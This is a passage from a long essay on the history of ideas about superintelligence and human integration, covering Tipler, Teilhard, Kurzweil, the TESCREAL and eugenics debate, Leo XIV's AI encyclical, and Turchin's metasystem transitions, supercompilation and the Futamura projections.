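In 1998 two teams of astronomers measuring distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If the acceleration lasts, the universe will never collapse, and distant regions will eventually be unable to exchange signals. The theory would then have neither the energy source nor the connected computer it requires. Tipler replied that life would halt the acceleration by turning ordinary matter into energy through a process that would also cancel the energy of empty space. Nobody has observed that process. Results published in 2025 from a large galaxy survey, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, hint that the acceleration may be weakening. A collapse is therefore not strictly excluded, but weaker acceleration alone would not cause one.

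To his credit, Tipler made testable predictions. In 1994 he predicted that the Higgs boson, then undiscovered, would have a mass of about 220 gigaelectronvolts. Physicists at CERN found it in 2012, with a mass of 125 gigaelectronvolts.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

Steinhart also traces Teilhard's influence to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He cites Moravec on copying a brain's program into a computer and on recovering the dead by simulation, ideas he says Moravec took up from Barrow and Tipler. He does not quote Moravec crediting Teilhard, so on this evidence Teilhard's influence on Moravec was indirect.

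The evidence that Teilhard influenced Kurzweil is weaker. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil writes that evolution moves "inexorably toward our conception of God, albeit never reaching this ideal". This resembles Teilhard's view, except that Teilhard's Omega must already exist in order to attract anyone. Kurzweil doesn't name Teilhard in any of the passages that Steinhart quotes, and his history of the word "singularity" starts with the mathematician John von Neumann, followed by Good and Vinge.

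Steinhart also makes Teilhard and Kurzweil look more alike by sorting Teilhard's remarks under Kurzweil's epochs. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, and the first four are physics and chemistry, biology, brains, and technology. But Steinhart lists the stages that Teilhard himself observed as stars, planets, living things and intelligence, which is a different series.

He says many transhumanists work within Teilhard's framework without knowing where it came from. This may be true, since people often use ideas without knowing who first had them, but it is very hard to check, because writers who don't know their source can't acknowledge it. Nick Bostrom's 2005 history of transhumanist thought mentions Teilhard only once, in passing.

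### Was Teilhard the first to describe a Singularity?

Steinhart's boldest claim is that Teilhard was "almost surely the first" to discuss technological progress accelerating to a Singularity, in which human intelligence becomes superintelligence. A fair amount of Teilhard's writing supports this. He saw technology growing in "geometrical progression" and described machines that act on one another, "accelerating and multiplying their own growth", until they form a network around the globe. He thought that discoveries about genes might let thought "artificially perfect the thinking instrument itself", a recursive process of brains improving brains that he wrote about decades before Kurzweil. He also expected humanity to reach a critical point he called the entry into the super-human.

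Teilhard was not the first to expect acceleration towards a limit. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams applied the idea of phases from physical chemistry to human thought. He gave the mechanical phase 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, and supposed that each later phase would last the square root of the previous phase's length in years. The electrical phase would then last about seventeen years and the next about four, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams did not predict superhuman minds, but the British physicist J. D. Bernal did in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), where he imagined surgeons and engineers connecting human brains into compound minds that outlive their members. Teilhard wrote *The Phenomenon of Man* about ten years later. He may have been the first to combine acceleration and a collective superhuman mind in one theory, which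 is a narrower claim than Steinhart's.

Steinhart's own account raises a further difficulty because it describes two events. In the first, which resembles Kurzweil's Singularity, technology changes rapidly and fuses with humanity. Steinhart says that Teilhard's critical point comes later and is the parousia, the return of Christ. Teilhard wrote that the "parousiac spark" could only pass between Heaven and a humanity that had reached collective maturity. Technical progress might bring about that maturity, but it cannot bring about the parousia on its own.

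Steinhart replaces consciousness with computation to make Teilhard's ideas usable for transhumanists. He measures complexity using the physicist Charles Bennett's concept of logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. A million random digits are shallow because the shortest program contains the list and prints it, while an organism is deep because its structure records a long history. This partly answers Medawar's complaint that nobody has a scale for complexity. But logical depth gives only a minimum time, which explains why deep objects cannot appear early but does not imply that they must appear at all. It therefore cannot replace the radial energy that Teilhard thought drove evolution towards greater complexity.

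Steinhart's definition of computing power is less successful. He says one computer is more powerful than another if it can simulate the other and the other cannot simulate it. But with enough memory and time, an old laptop can simulate a supercomputer, so the two are equal on this definition. He would have to add limits on time or memory before the definition could rank the machines that are supposed to become superintelligent.

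The translation also changes what is supposed to join. Steinhart imagines the Earth's land surface covered by a solar-powered layer of tiny machines into which people and all other living things have been copied. He can cite Teilhard's description of the noosphere as "a stupendous thinking machine", but Teilhard meant a union of distinct persons through love. Steinhart tries to preserve this with a final state in which every mind contains a perfect simulation of every other mind but remains a separate program. Two enemies could also meet that condition, so it does not ensure a union through love.

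Steinhart treats Omega as the goal at which the process ends, but he also quotes Teilhard's insistence that the centre of unification must be "pre-existing and transcendent". If Omega already exists, it cannot be a goal that nobody has reached yet, and engineers cannot build it.

Steinhart is more cautious about prediction than Teilhard, who had ruled out extinction. He says projections from present trends can at most give some probability that humanity will reach the later epochs.

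### Race, eugenics and the ancestry of AI

Steinhart quotes with approval a passage of *The Phenomenon of Man* in which Teilhard calls for "a nobly human form of eugenics", first for individuals and then for societies. The theologian John Slattery argued in articles from 2017 and 2018 that, from the 1920s until his death, Teilhard supported eugenics and believed that races were unequal. His evidence includes a 1929 letter in which Teilhard doubted that the Chinese had the same human value as whites and attributed the difference to a natural racial foundation. Slattery concluded that these views were part of Teilhard's theology and that admirers had ignored them.

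John Haught, a Catholic theologian who has written widely on evolution, replied in the magazine *Commonweal* in 2019 that Slattery had collected stray remarks and interpreted all of Teilhard's work through them. Haught sees the work as being about hope for an unfinished universe and not dependent on any ranking of peoples. Steinhart offers some support for this view, writing that Teilhard did not reserve the kingdom of heaven for any racial or economic elite.

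Both are partly right. Teilhard called for eugenics in his main book, so nobody can dismiss it as a private lapse. His ranking of peoples is also connected to his theory, because anyone who believes that evolution has one direction can ask which groups are ahead. Teilhard did, and his footnote on the Tasmanians is one result. But believing that all humans are converging does not require ranking them, and a reader who rejects the idea of a single direction has no scale for ranking anyone.

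In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the broader charge that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most kinds of intellectual work, descends from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. TESCREAL is their acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism, movements that share members, donors and a hope of surpassing present humanity. They reasonably count Huxley as one of the links, since he became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959, the year he wrote the introduction to Teilhard's book. Gebru and Torres want engineers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test, instead of a machine for everything.

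Eli Sennesh and James Hughes had already attacked the acronym in 2023. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and objected that it groups together people with opposed politics and leaves out the movement's left-wing ancestors, notably the Marxist Bernal. Another objection is logical, since a belief can have disreputable origins and still be true.

Gebru and Torres can answer that origins matter because they are explaining why companies pursue this goal. They have some direct evidence, such as the founders of DeepMind meeting their early investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit of 2010. That meeting shows that these circles helped start a leading AI company, but not that eugenics guided what the company built. It is even weaker evidence about Teilhard, since Huxley was a eugenicist long before he met him.

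### Leo XIV and Ilia Delio

In 1962 the Holy Office, which supervised Catholic doctrine, warned that Teilhard's works contained ambiguities and serious errors. But Benedict XVI praised his vision of the cosmos as a liturgy in 2009, and Francis cited him in a footnote to his 2015 encyclical on the environment. Teilhard therefore had some standing in Rome when the popes addressed AI.

Within days of his election in May 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, who had responded to the first industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. A year later he issued the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a papal letter of high authority on "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's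 *Rerum Novarum*.

The anniversary connects AI with the tradition of *Rerum Novarum*, which was about factory workers. Leo XIII defended their right to form associations and to earn a wage on which a frugal worker could live, and he wanted the state to protect those who could not protect themselves. He based these demands on a dignity that workers already had, whereas Teilhard found mass unemployment reassuring.

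Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian who has drawn on Teilhard for many years, argued in *Re-Enchanting the Earth* (2020) that AI could help people become more deeply connected. On 8 June 2026, two weeks after Pope Leo's encyclical came out, she published her objection to it in *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*. She reduces the encyclical's answer to the question of what it means to be human to one word, "remain". She says this answer is too small for both the tradition Leo invokes and the present moment.

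Teilhard's ideas considerably strengthen her objection. If humanity is still evolving, the human nature that the Church wants to safeguard is a stage in a longer process. Christians have always hoped that humanity would be transformed as well as protected, and a pope who defended only what people are now would leave that hope to the transhumanists.

Leo's emphasis, however, has an advantage when people are left behind. A person whose dignity is already complete has a claim against an employer or a government today, whatever machines can do and wherever evolution may be going. If people's worth depended on what they were becoming, those who were slow to change would have less of it, and the dispute over eugenics shows where that reasoning can lead. Delio can avoid this ranking by holding that every person has full dignity now, even though humanity is unfinished. She would then have to explain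 what protects a person who does not want to join the larger whole, for which Teilhard relied on sympathy.

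## Turchin's metasystem transition, 1977

Valentin Turchin, like Teilhard, expected people to join into a larger whole. He argued from cybernetics rather than faith, and as a Soviet dissident he had personal reasons to worry about what such a whole might do to its members.

Born in 1931, Turchin worked at a physics institute in Obninsk, near Moscow, and then at the Institute of Applied Mathematics. In those years he created Refal, a programming language that became widely used in the Soviet Union. In 1968 he joined hundreds of intellectuals in protesting the persecution of dissidents, and his essay "The Inertia of Fear", an attack on what remained of Stalinism, circulated in typescript. In September 1973 he defended the physicist Andrei Sakharov against attacks in the Soviet press. His institute demoted him and then dismissed him the following July, and other employers turned him away. He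 chaired the Moscow chapter of Amnesty International while his wife, a mathematician, supported the family. In 1977 he emigrated to the United States, where he taught at the City University of New York. He died in 2010.

Turchin had written his main book before these troubles began. A leading Soviet publisher accepted it but then dropped it because of his political activities, and *The Phenomenon of Science* came out in New York in 1977 instead. The historian Loren Graham writes in the foreword that the title probably echoes *The Phenomenon of Man* on purpose. Turchin quotes Teilhard's description of humanity as the "leading shoot of evolution", and in his last chapter he gives that place to science. But his opening chapter explains growing complexity by trial and error, which in living things means natural selection, and he uses neither Teilhard's radial energy nor his Omega.

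### Two definitions

Turchin's third chapter, *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, starts from what he calls an organism's highest controlling device, its most recent and most highly organised part. Evolution makes many copies of this device, labelled A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. A new subsystem, X, then forms by trial and error and controls all of them. X and the copies together are the metasystem, and its formation is the metasystem transition. In the later version on Principia Cybernetica Web, the original system is S, the result is S′, and the new mechanism controls how many S-systems are produced as well as how they behave.

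The same chapter gives a second definition, based on behaviour, which Turchin and Joslyn later condensed into "control of A = A′". An army satisfies both definitions, since it has many similar soldiers under a command, and commanding is a different activity from fighting. Other cases satisfy only one. When single cells first joined into many-celled animals, many similar units became one system, which fits the first definition, but Turchin left this event out of his main sequence because it changed the structure of organisms and not the kind of thing they could do. He called it "a technical question, so to speak". By 1993 he and Joslyn were calling the same event the classic example of a metasystem transition.

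### From position to culture

Turchin's sequence has six steps:

- control of position = movement
- control of movement = irritability
- control of irritability = complex reflex
- control of reflexes = associating
- control of associating = thinking
- control of thinking = culture

In the earliest cells, the parts responsible for metabolism and reproduction lay wherever chance put them. Then membranes, cilia and flagella appeared and set them in motion. Turchin says this movement was at first unrelated to the cell's surroundings. A flagellum that beats in this way changes the cell's position but senses nothing, so it does not control position as a thermostat controls temperature. Turchin's structural definition also requires copies of one system, and the parts of a cell are not copies.

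Irritability fits much better. An outside influence changes one part of the cell, and the change spreads to the parts that produce movement. Some bacteria, for example, sense the concentration of sugar around them and steer by it, swimming straight on while it rises and turning more often when it falls.

In the complex reflex, a net of nerve cells comes between the stimulus and the muscle. The response depends on the state of the net as well as the stimulus, so a hungry animal may snap at something that a fed one ignores. The formula treats this step as a single metasystem transition, although a later page on Principia Cybernetica Web acknowledges that nerve nets probably developed through a series of them.

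An animal with only inborn reflexes reacts in the same way all its life. Associating makes the connections variable. If a dog always hears a whistle when it gets food, the whistle alone will eventually make it salivate, as in Ivan Pavlov's experiments. A separate controller is harder to find here. When a sea slug learns to ignore a harmless touch, the connections in the reflex pathway itself grow weaker, and no higher device has to act on them. Turchin insists that his formulas describe only behaviour, not wiring, which answers the objection but also means that this step needs no X.

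In Turchin's account, thinking begins when an animal can connect things it has never encountered together. His example is an elder tree in the garden and an uncle in Kiev. Most such connections are useless, but a person who has no hammer may look at a bronze bust of Napoleon and see that it could drive a nail. A dog knows that a bench can be moved, and if someone puts the bench by a fence, the dog will use it to jump over. But Turchin thinks the dog will never work out that it could drag the bench to the fence itself.

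Turchin models the difference between animals and humans with a table of moves. Suppose an animal knows that situation A can lead to B, C or D, that D can lead to G, H, I or J, and that I can lead to B, C or Z. It is in A and wants to reach Z. No entry leads directly from A to Z, so the animal does nothing or tries moves at random. A human tries the moves in imagination and finds the route A → D → I → Z. The human then adds this route to the table, although it did not come from the environment.

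Turchin's own evidence makes the boundary less sharp. He reports that apes have stacked cubes to reach a lure and split a stick to fit it into a pipe. He still places the boundary between apes and humans, because at some point our ancestors' control of associating "crossed a threshold" and became important for survival. But if apes already had some of this control, humans gained more of it, whereas a metasystem transition is supposed to create a new level. He says that his account of thinking is a hypothesis.

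The last step, to culture, depends on language, which people use both to exchange messages and to build models of the world that no single brain could hold. Turchin regards society as a "super-being" whose body includes everyone's bodies, houses, machines and books, and whose nervous system is language. In a mostly admiring review, *The Phenomenon of Science, by Valentin F. Turchin*, Joslyn (1986) objects that a new level should appear after the systems it controls, whereas mind and culture undoubtedly arose together. Other primates may even have a rudimentary culture.

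This step also differs in scale, because it joins many organisms, while the first five change what one organism can do. Turchin compares it with the origin of many-celled animals, which he had left out of the sequence. He includes society because people joined by language can do something new. He accepts that an anthill is a single organism and a metasystem in relation to the ant, but calls it a blind alley because the ants' brains have no contact and build no new models of reality. So joining organisms is not enough for a new stage in evolution, even when it produces a metasystem.

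### Growth below the new level

Turchin claims that the controller, X, begins to form while the units it controls, the A's, are still few, although one might expect it to appear once there are many. The A's then multiply, because having more of them benefits the organism once they are under control. He calls this the law of branching growth of the penultimate level.

Turchin's main example is the human cerebral cortex, where he thinks the brain stores associations. An animal that can only record what its surroundings impose on it has limited use for more storage. Once it can combine associations at will, each new one can be combined with all the others, so a larger cortex becomes a much greater advantage. He illustrates the result by comparing the cortical area of a horse, an orangutan and a human.

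Joslyn found the example intriguing but the law poorly explained. He supposed that extra copies are no longer a disadvantage after the transition, so nothing holds back exponential growth. The law is also difficult to test on the cortex. A bottlenose dolphin's cortex has a larger surface than a human's, so either dolphins control their associations too or a cortex can grow large for other reasons. Because nobody can date the beginning of imagination, we can't check whether it came before the cortex grew.

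Under Turchin's law, control comes first and causes growth, but where the dates are known, growth can come first. Cleveland installed electric traffic lights in 1914, when Americans already owned well over a million cars. The traffic created the need for control. Turchin could point out that the number of cars then grew more than tenfold, which may have been possible only with traffic control, but the considerable growth before 1914 still doesn't fit his law.

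Turchin's other idea about growth is that one transition can lead to many. In *From Step to Step*, he imagines a baby at the bottom of a giant stone stairway. For years it cannot climb even one step, but once it grows tall enough to climb the first, it can climb all the others too. He calls this the stairway effect and compares it with freezing. Once the molecules of a cooling liquid move little enough to hold their neighbours in place, the crystal spreads from one molecule to the next.

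Turchin's example from human history is toolmaking. People make tool B to work on material A. Tool B is itself an object they can improve, so they make tool C to produce better B's, then tool D to produce better C's. The difficult step was learning to make a tool for a purpose, and after that the series had no obvious end. The series needs a larger system in which the steps can keep repeating, which Turchin calls an ultrametasystem. Here that system is human production, which he follows through farming, metal smelting and the steam engine to the computer, which controls the engines.

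Some of these stages involve real control. Farmers decide which plants grow and which animals breed, whereas hunters and gatherers took what they found. But Turchin also counts the first spear with a stone point, because its maker combined two formerly separate tools, even though neither part controls the other. To show that the spear was hard to invent, he cites the Tasmanians, who had no such spears, and calls them the most backward people known to ethnography. Like Teilhard, he writes of them as extinct.

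### From fingers to formal languages

Turchin first devised the metasystem transition to explain the symbols scientists use and later extended it to living things, so the theory should be strongest when applied to mathematics.

In Turchin's story about counting, a scout named Uu watches a cave where an enemy tribe may be preparing an ambush. Uu bends a finger whenever a man goes in and straightens one whenever a man comes out. His bent fingers are a model of the cave, which he uses to track how many men are inside when he cannot see them. He could keep track of three or four men in his head, but if 25 go in and 13 come out, he needs a model outside it, and since he will run out of fingers, he also needs pebbles or sticks.

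With arithmetic he no longer has to match every event. If he counts 25 going in and 13 coming out, he can subtract to find that 12 are still inside. Counting is now one step in a procedure that uses its results. Numbers could also be studied in themselves, as they were by the Pythagoreans, who found that halving a string's length raises its note by an octave.

Algebra deals with calculations themselves. From x + b = a it follows that x = a − b, whatever the numbers are. A formula can also determine which sums to do. For example, (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² gives a quick way to square 103. With a as 100 and b as 3, the answer is 10,000 + 600 + 9, or 10,609.

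In the theory of formal languages, the expressions and rules of algebra themselves become objects of study. A mathematician lists the permitted symbols and the rules for getting from one line to the next, then asks what can be derived from them. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine could check, contains a statement about numbers that nobody can prove or refute within the system.

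This series fits Turchin's idea better than the evolution of the cell does, because at each stage people work on the procedures of the stage before. But the number of stages is again uncertain. In *From Thales to Euclid*, Turchin calls proof the greatest contribution of the Greeks. Since proof controls which formulas mathematicians accept, there is a good case for counting it as a separate stage between arithmetic and algebra.

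Studying an activity is also different from controlling it. Gödel's theorem is about formal proofs, but it does not control how anyone writes one. The prefix "meta" covers both relations, but Turchin's formula requires control. A program that rewrites other programs, which Turchin also worked on, meets that requirement more clearly.

### Super-beings and human plankton

In the last chapter, Turchin describes science as the highest level that evolution has reached. Science was growing so fast that it had become hard to manage. The number of scientific articles doubled every 12 to 15 years, and scientists could no longer read all the new work in their own narrow fields. He called for scientific control of science as the next transition.

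He thought this would require a completely formalised scientific language. Machines could then organise what scientists knew, do the routine work and eventually set up experiments, while people did whatever work was still creative. He was right that machines would take over much routine work. But he thought they could not deal satisfactorily with the flood of publications until the language was formalised, whereas search engines and language models now work on ordinary prose.

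Turchin had no doubt that people's nervous systems would one day exchange information directly, perhaps fairly soon. According to his theory, a new system of control would then have to form above the joined network. Each person might experience it as something alien, but he thought it more probable, and more attractive, that individual souls would merge into "a single Supreme Soul", which could in principle be immortal.

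The chapter ends with doubts that Teilhard did not allow himself. People might not want to be joined. Someone who understood the brain well enough might adjust everyone's desires and produce a perfectly stable and happy society, as in the novels of Yevgeny Zamyatin and Aldous Huxley. Humans might even be as unsuitable for further integration as ants are. Turchin advised keeping as many different ways of living as possible, so that people could go back if they had made a mistake, and making sure that no system of control was ever final.

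Turchin and Joslyn were bolder in *The Cybernetic Manifesto* (Principia Cybernetica Web, dated October 1989). They predict that humanity will integrate in width, through a world society with a world government, and in depth, as some people connect their nervous systems directly and form "human super-beings". They expect several of these, whereas Teilhard had expected all of humanity to converge. They reason that life grows like a pyramid and keeps its lower levels, which is why single-celled organisms still flourish alongside animals.

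The people who join are to become immortal. The Manifesto describes a person as a form of organisation, which might survive a change in the material it is made from. It also gives an evolutionary argument for keeping people alive. In natural selection, new genes are tested by building new bodies, and the old ones have to die to make room. Culture develops through trying out new ideas inside brains, so each death removes a source of them.

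The argument does not account for one use of death in human societies, removing people from power. An immortal dictator would be very close to the final system of control that Turchin had warned against twelve years earlier.

### Freedom as a condition

Turchin described totalitarianism as a failed attempt at integration, which achieves unity by removing the differences between people and so loses their creativity. He did not regard the Soviet Union as an early form of the super-being. His examples of the people totalitarianism produces seem to be based on people he had observed. They include a scientist who loses his curiosity near certain subjects and a man who would die for his country but trembles before its leader. Turchin believed that people need to belong to something larger and that totalitarian states exploit this need. He did not think the remedy was to leave everyone alone, because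 he believed that a society of isolated individuals drives people towards such states.

Turchin therefore wanted both integration and freedom, and argued that evolution had already combined them once. Cells in an animal's body still metabolize and divide, and the animal's life depends on this. In the same way, he argued, the free creative act is the "biological function" of a human being, and a super-being would have to preserve it.

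The comparison with cells weakens Turchin's argument. Most nerve cells never divide again, and the body routinely makes cells destroy themselves when it no longer needs them. Turchin himself wrote in the third chapter that parts become specialised when they join a metasystem and lose their capacity for other activities. If people joined a larger whole as cells do, many would lose freedoms that the whole had no use for.

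Another safeguard in the Manifesto is that integration "can only be free". Turchin and Joslyn expect most people to decline, and call them "human plankton". They also predict that the integrated minority will control the universe and that nobody else will be able to compete with it. A person who stays out keeps the right to refuse but has no say in what the super-beings do next. In this respect the plan gives less protection than an ordinary democracy, where people who dislike the government can still vote.

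Turchin did propose something more practical for existing societies, which he called scientific socialism. He argued for it in the revised version of *The Inertia of Fear*, which appeared in English in 1981. As Joslyn explains it, people have close relationships with family, friends and colleagues, and distant ones with strangers and celebrities. Western voters mostly have only a distant relationship with the politicians who represent them, and Turchin wanted to build government out of close relationships instead. Groups of perhaps ten people who know one another well would each choose a representative by consensus. The representatives would then form groups of ten and do the same, and so on up to a world president. Any group could recall its representative.

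If N is the population and v the size of a group, the number of levels is

d = log N / log v

For five billion people in groups of ten, d, the number of levels, is about 9.7. A representative has to know nine other people at each level, so the president would need about 87 close relationships. Turchin thought a person could maintain fewer than 100, so the scheme only just fits within that limit.

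The history of Turchin's own country gives reason to be wary of his scheme. Under the 1918 constitution of Soviet Russia, local councils elected delegates to higher ones, and voters could recall their deputies. Neither rule prevented one-party dictatorship. Turchin's scheme differs in that the members of each group would know one another well, which might help them resist orders from above but would also make it easier for them to inform on one another.

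### How many levels?

Turchin writes that any qualitative change is probably due to a metasystem transition somewhere in the structure of a system. On that assumption, historians will find a transition wherever they look, and the more an invention changed, the higher the level at which they will place it.

Turchin's lists of transitions vary. The sequence in the book begins with movement and leaves out the origin of multicellular animals. Joslyn suggested in 1986 that the origin of life was also a transition, and the Manifesto, three years later, includes self-replicating molecules and multicellular organisms among its examples. Other theorists' lists of levels vary too. An essay published on Integral World compares its author's scheme with Tyler Volk's. Volk goes directly from molecules to cells, while the essay counts several kinds of molecule as separate levels. Both accept that all these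 forms exist but disagree about which ones count as separate levels.

Turchin's functional definition is a partial reply, because it counts a bigger assembly as a new level only if a new activity controls the old one. But somebody still has to decide how finely to divide activities, and the nerve net shows that several transitions can be mistaken for one.

In his review, Joslyn tried to formalise the idea mathematically. He started with at least four elements and introduced a higher level that divided them into at least two groups, with each element in exactly one group. These conditions don't require control, so four eggs in two boxes would satisfy them. Joslyn formalised the joining of elements but left out control, which is what distinguishes Turchin's theory. The later definition goes to the opposite extreme, since even the lone thermostat with its timer satisfies it.

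Joslyn also made a more promising suggestion, to use information theory. Turchin says that in every transition something fixed becomes variable, and entropy measures variability. The entropy of an animal's response to a whistle is zero if it always responds the same way, and log₂ 4, or 2 bits, if learning can leave it with any one of four equally likely responses. Someone could then look for points in evolution where such a quantity rises sharply. The measurement would have to distinguish control from noise, though, because a broken thermostat that switches on and off at random also behaves variably.

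Even a good count of past levels would not determine the next one. The formula "control of A = A′" implies that whatever comes after culture will control it, but not what that will be or when it will appear. Turchin's last chapter alone has three candidates that fit the formula: critical thinking and the science that grew out of it, scientific management of science, and a network of joined nervous systems.

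## Metasystem transitions between computer programs

It is easier to establish what controls what in a computer than in an early cell, because the controller and the thing it controls can both be programs that anyone can read. The design associated with von Neumann keeps programs in memory alongside the numbers they work on, so one program can take another as its data. On Principia Cybernetica Web, Turchin and Joslyn treat this design as a metasystem transition, because the stored program controls the arithmetic that was the highest activity of a mechanical calculator. They count the translator for Fortran, an early programming language, as a third level because it produces the program that controls the arithmetic.

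In *Program transformation with metasystem transitions*, Turchin (1993) writes S₂ > S₁ to mean that S₂ "examines, controls, and manipulates" S₁. If a program F works on data D, then F > D, and a program that works on F adds a level above F.

### Refal and the supercompiler

Turchin designed his language, Refal, so that a computer could make metasystem transitions and repeat them automatically. A Refal program is a list of rules, each with a pattern on the left and its replacement on the right. In simplified notation, two rules are enough to change every *a* in a string of *a*'s into *b*:

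- Fa(a x) = b Fa(x)
- Fa(empty) = empty

Here x stands for the rest of the string. The computer applies the first rule until no letters remain, so "aaa" becomes "bbb".

In Moscow in the early 1970s, Turchin began work on a program that would improve other programs. He called it a supercompiler because it supervises a program's run and compiles a new program from what happens. Most such systems rewrite a program step by step according to fixed rules. The supercompiler instead runs the original program on partly unknown input, records the possible states and the transitions between them, and writes a new program from that record.

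Suppose a second function, Fb, changes every *b* into *c*, and the whole program is F(x) = Fb(Fa(x)). The computer has to go through the string twice. The supercompiler starts with x unknown and considers two cases. If x is empty, so is the result. If x begins with *a*, Fa produces a *b* followed by Fa(rest), and Fb turns that *b* into *c*. What remains to be computed is Fb(Fa(rest)), which has the same form as the starting expression, so the supercompiler can stop and write a loop:

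- F(a x) = c F(x)
- F(empty) = empty

The new program goes through the string once and never produces a *b*.

The method can also solve problems. In *The Concept of a Supercompiler* (1986), Turchin describes giving the supercompiler a program that checks whether a binary number x satisfies 11011110 + x = 100010100. The supercompiler reduced this to a program that checks whether x is 110110. In decimal, it had solved 222 + x = 276 to get x = 54.

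States do not always repeat exactly, so the record could grow for ever. When a new state is too similar to an earlier one, the supercompiler puts a variable in place of the parts that differ and continues from the more general state. Turchin calls this generalisation and considers it the crucial part of the method. Generalising too early discards information that could have simplified the program, and generalising too late can keep the process from ever ending.

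### Fixing one input

Partial evaluation is a narrower technique, which simplifies a program when some of its input is known. *Compilers for free with weval*, a 2024 blog post, introduces it with the usual example, a program that computes x to the power n. The program sets a result to 1 and a counter to 0. While the counter is below n, it multiplies the result by x and adds 1 to the counter.

If n is 3, the program tests whether 0, 1, 2 and 3 are below 3. The first three tests succeed and the last fails, whatever x is. A specialiser, a program that does partial evaluation, can therefore do all four tests in advance and remove the counter and the loop, leaving 1·x·x·x, or x·x·x. For x = 5 both programs give 125, but the new one only multiplies.

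Fixing x instead of n is much less useful. If x is 5 and n is unknown, a specialiser that calculates everything it can will get 1, 5, 25, 125 and so on without reaching the same state twice. To finish, it has to treat the result as unknown, which means keeping the loop.

In general, let p(s, d) be the result of running program p on a known input s and a remaining input d. A specialiser, spec, takes p and s and returns a program r that needs only d:

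spec(p, s) = r, where r(d) = p(s, d) for every d

In the example, p is the power program, s is 3, d is x and r is the program x·x·x. The equation guarantees that r gives the same answers as p, but not that it runs faster. A trivial specialiser could satisfy the equation by storing p and s together without simplifying anything.

### The three Futamura projections

The Japanese computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura saw in 1971 that a specialiser could produce compilers. A program in a language that the machine does not execute directly is usually run with a compiler or an interpreter. A compiler translates the whole program once, while an interpreter carries out the instructions one by one and has to work out what they mean on every run, which is slow. An interpreter, int, takes two inputs, the source program and that program's data d, so a specialiser can fix the first.

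The first projection specialises the interpreter to one source program:

target = spec(int, source), so target(d) = int(source, d)

The target gives the same results as the source program, but it no longer needs the interpreter. The specialiser has compiled it.

Anyone who compiles many programs in this way runs spec again and again with the same first input, int. But spec is itself a program with two inputs, so a specialiser can fix that input too. This is the second projection:

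compiler = spec(spec, int), so compiler(source) = spec(int, source) = target

The third projection fixes the specialiser itself as the repeated input, for someone who wants compilers for many languages:

cogen = spec(spec, spec), so cogen(int) = spec(spec, int) = compiler

Cogen is a compiler generator that turns an interpreter for a new language into a compiler. The second and third projections work only if the specialiser can process programs in the language it is written in, and Turchin required this of his supercompiler. He found the route from interpreters to compilers independently, several years after Futamura.

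The levels of control can be counted in Turchin's notation by counting every program above the data.

| Step | Chain of control | Levels | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct run | source > data | 1 | Answer |
| Interpretation | int > source > data | 2 | Answer |
| First projection | spec > int > source > data | 3 | Compiled program |
| Second projection | spec > spec > int > source > data | 4 | Compiler |
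| Third projection | spec > spec > spec > int > source > data | 5 | Compiler generator |

Some of the items on the right are still unknown while a projection runs. The first projection, for instance, has the source program but not its data. The extra levels are also temporary. Once the compiled program exists, it runs on the data with no interpreter or specialiser above it. In Turchin's account of evolution, by contrast, a new level stays in place and continues to control the ones below.

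### Forty times faster, after two minutes

Turchin tested the first projection on a short factorial program written in a simple language that he defined in about 70 lines of Refal. The supercompiler considered 44 possible states as building blocks and kept ten. The resulting program ran about 40 times faster than the interpreted one, and a test with Lisp gave about the same speedup. But supercompiling the factorial program took nearly two minutes on an IBM/370 mainframe.

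Turchin planned to remove most of that delay by applying the supercompiler to itself. He hoped for a 40-fold speedup from this and a further 10- to 20-fold speedup from a better implementation of Refal, which together would have cut two minutes to between 0.15 and 0.3 seconds. However, the supercompiler was too big and too slow to process itself. He compared the problem to building a flying machine, where a more powerful engine is also heavier.

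A group in Copenhagen achieved self-application first, with a simpler program called Mix. According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), the first full realisation of the projections on a computer came in 1985. Mix needed a person to mark which function calls it should eliminate. Turchin acknowledged that this made it small enough to apply to itself, and that his own group had probably put too much emphasis on automation. Nemytykh, Pinchuk and Turchin (1996) later described the first self-applicable model of a supercompiler, which accepted only a subset of Refal.

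More recent measurements show smaller gains on software that people use. Fallin and Bernstein (2025), in *Partial Evaluation, Whole-Program Compilation*, specialised the interpreter in SpiderMonkey, the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, and made programs run 2.17 times faster. For the standard Lua interpreter, the factor was 1.84. Turchin's factor of 40 came from interpreters he wrote as definitions, without much concern for speed, so they probably contained far more waste to remove.

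Supercompilation has been more difficult to put to practical use. Chen and Parreaux (2024), in *The Long Way to Deforestation (Technical Report)*, tried an available supercompiler on 66 programs averaging 16 lines each, and it failed to finish three of them in a reasonable time. They say this is because the method follows every path a program might take. A function that calls itself twice has more than a million paths after 20 rounds, and the supercompiler has to compare each new expression with earlier ones to decide when to stop. The program it produces can also be enormous. Simon Peyton Jones, who co-wrote a 2010 paper on supercompilation, told them privately that the speed-up had never outweighed the duplicated code.

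Chen and Parreaux also cite a proof that supercompilation can speed up a program only linearly, by at most a constant factor. A later technique, distillation, can do better. For example, it can turn a common way of reversing a list of n items, which takes about n²/2 steps, into one that takes about n. For 1,000 items, this cuts the number of steps from roughly 500,000 to 1,000. *The Next 700 Program Transformers* (2021) places supercompilation at level 1 of a hierarchy of such techniques and distillation, which builds on it, at level 2. Distillation does more, but the distiller that Chen and Parreaux tested failed to finish seven of the 66 programs.

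### A program that reproduces itself

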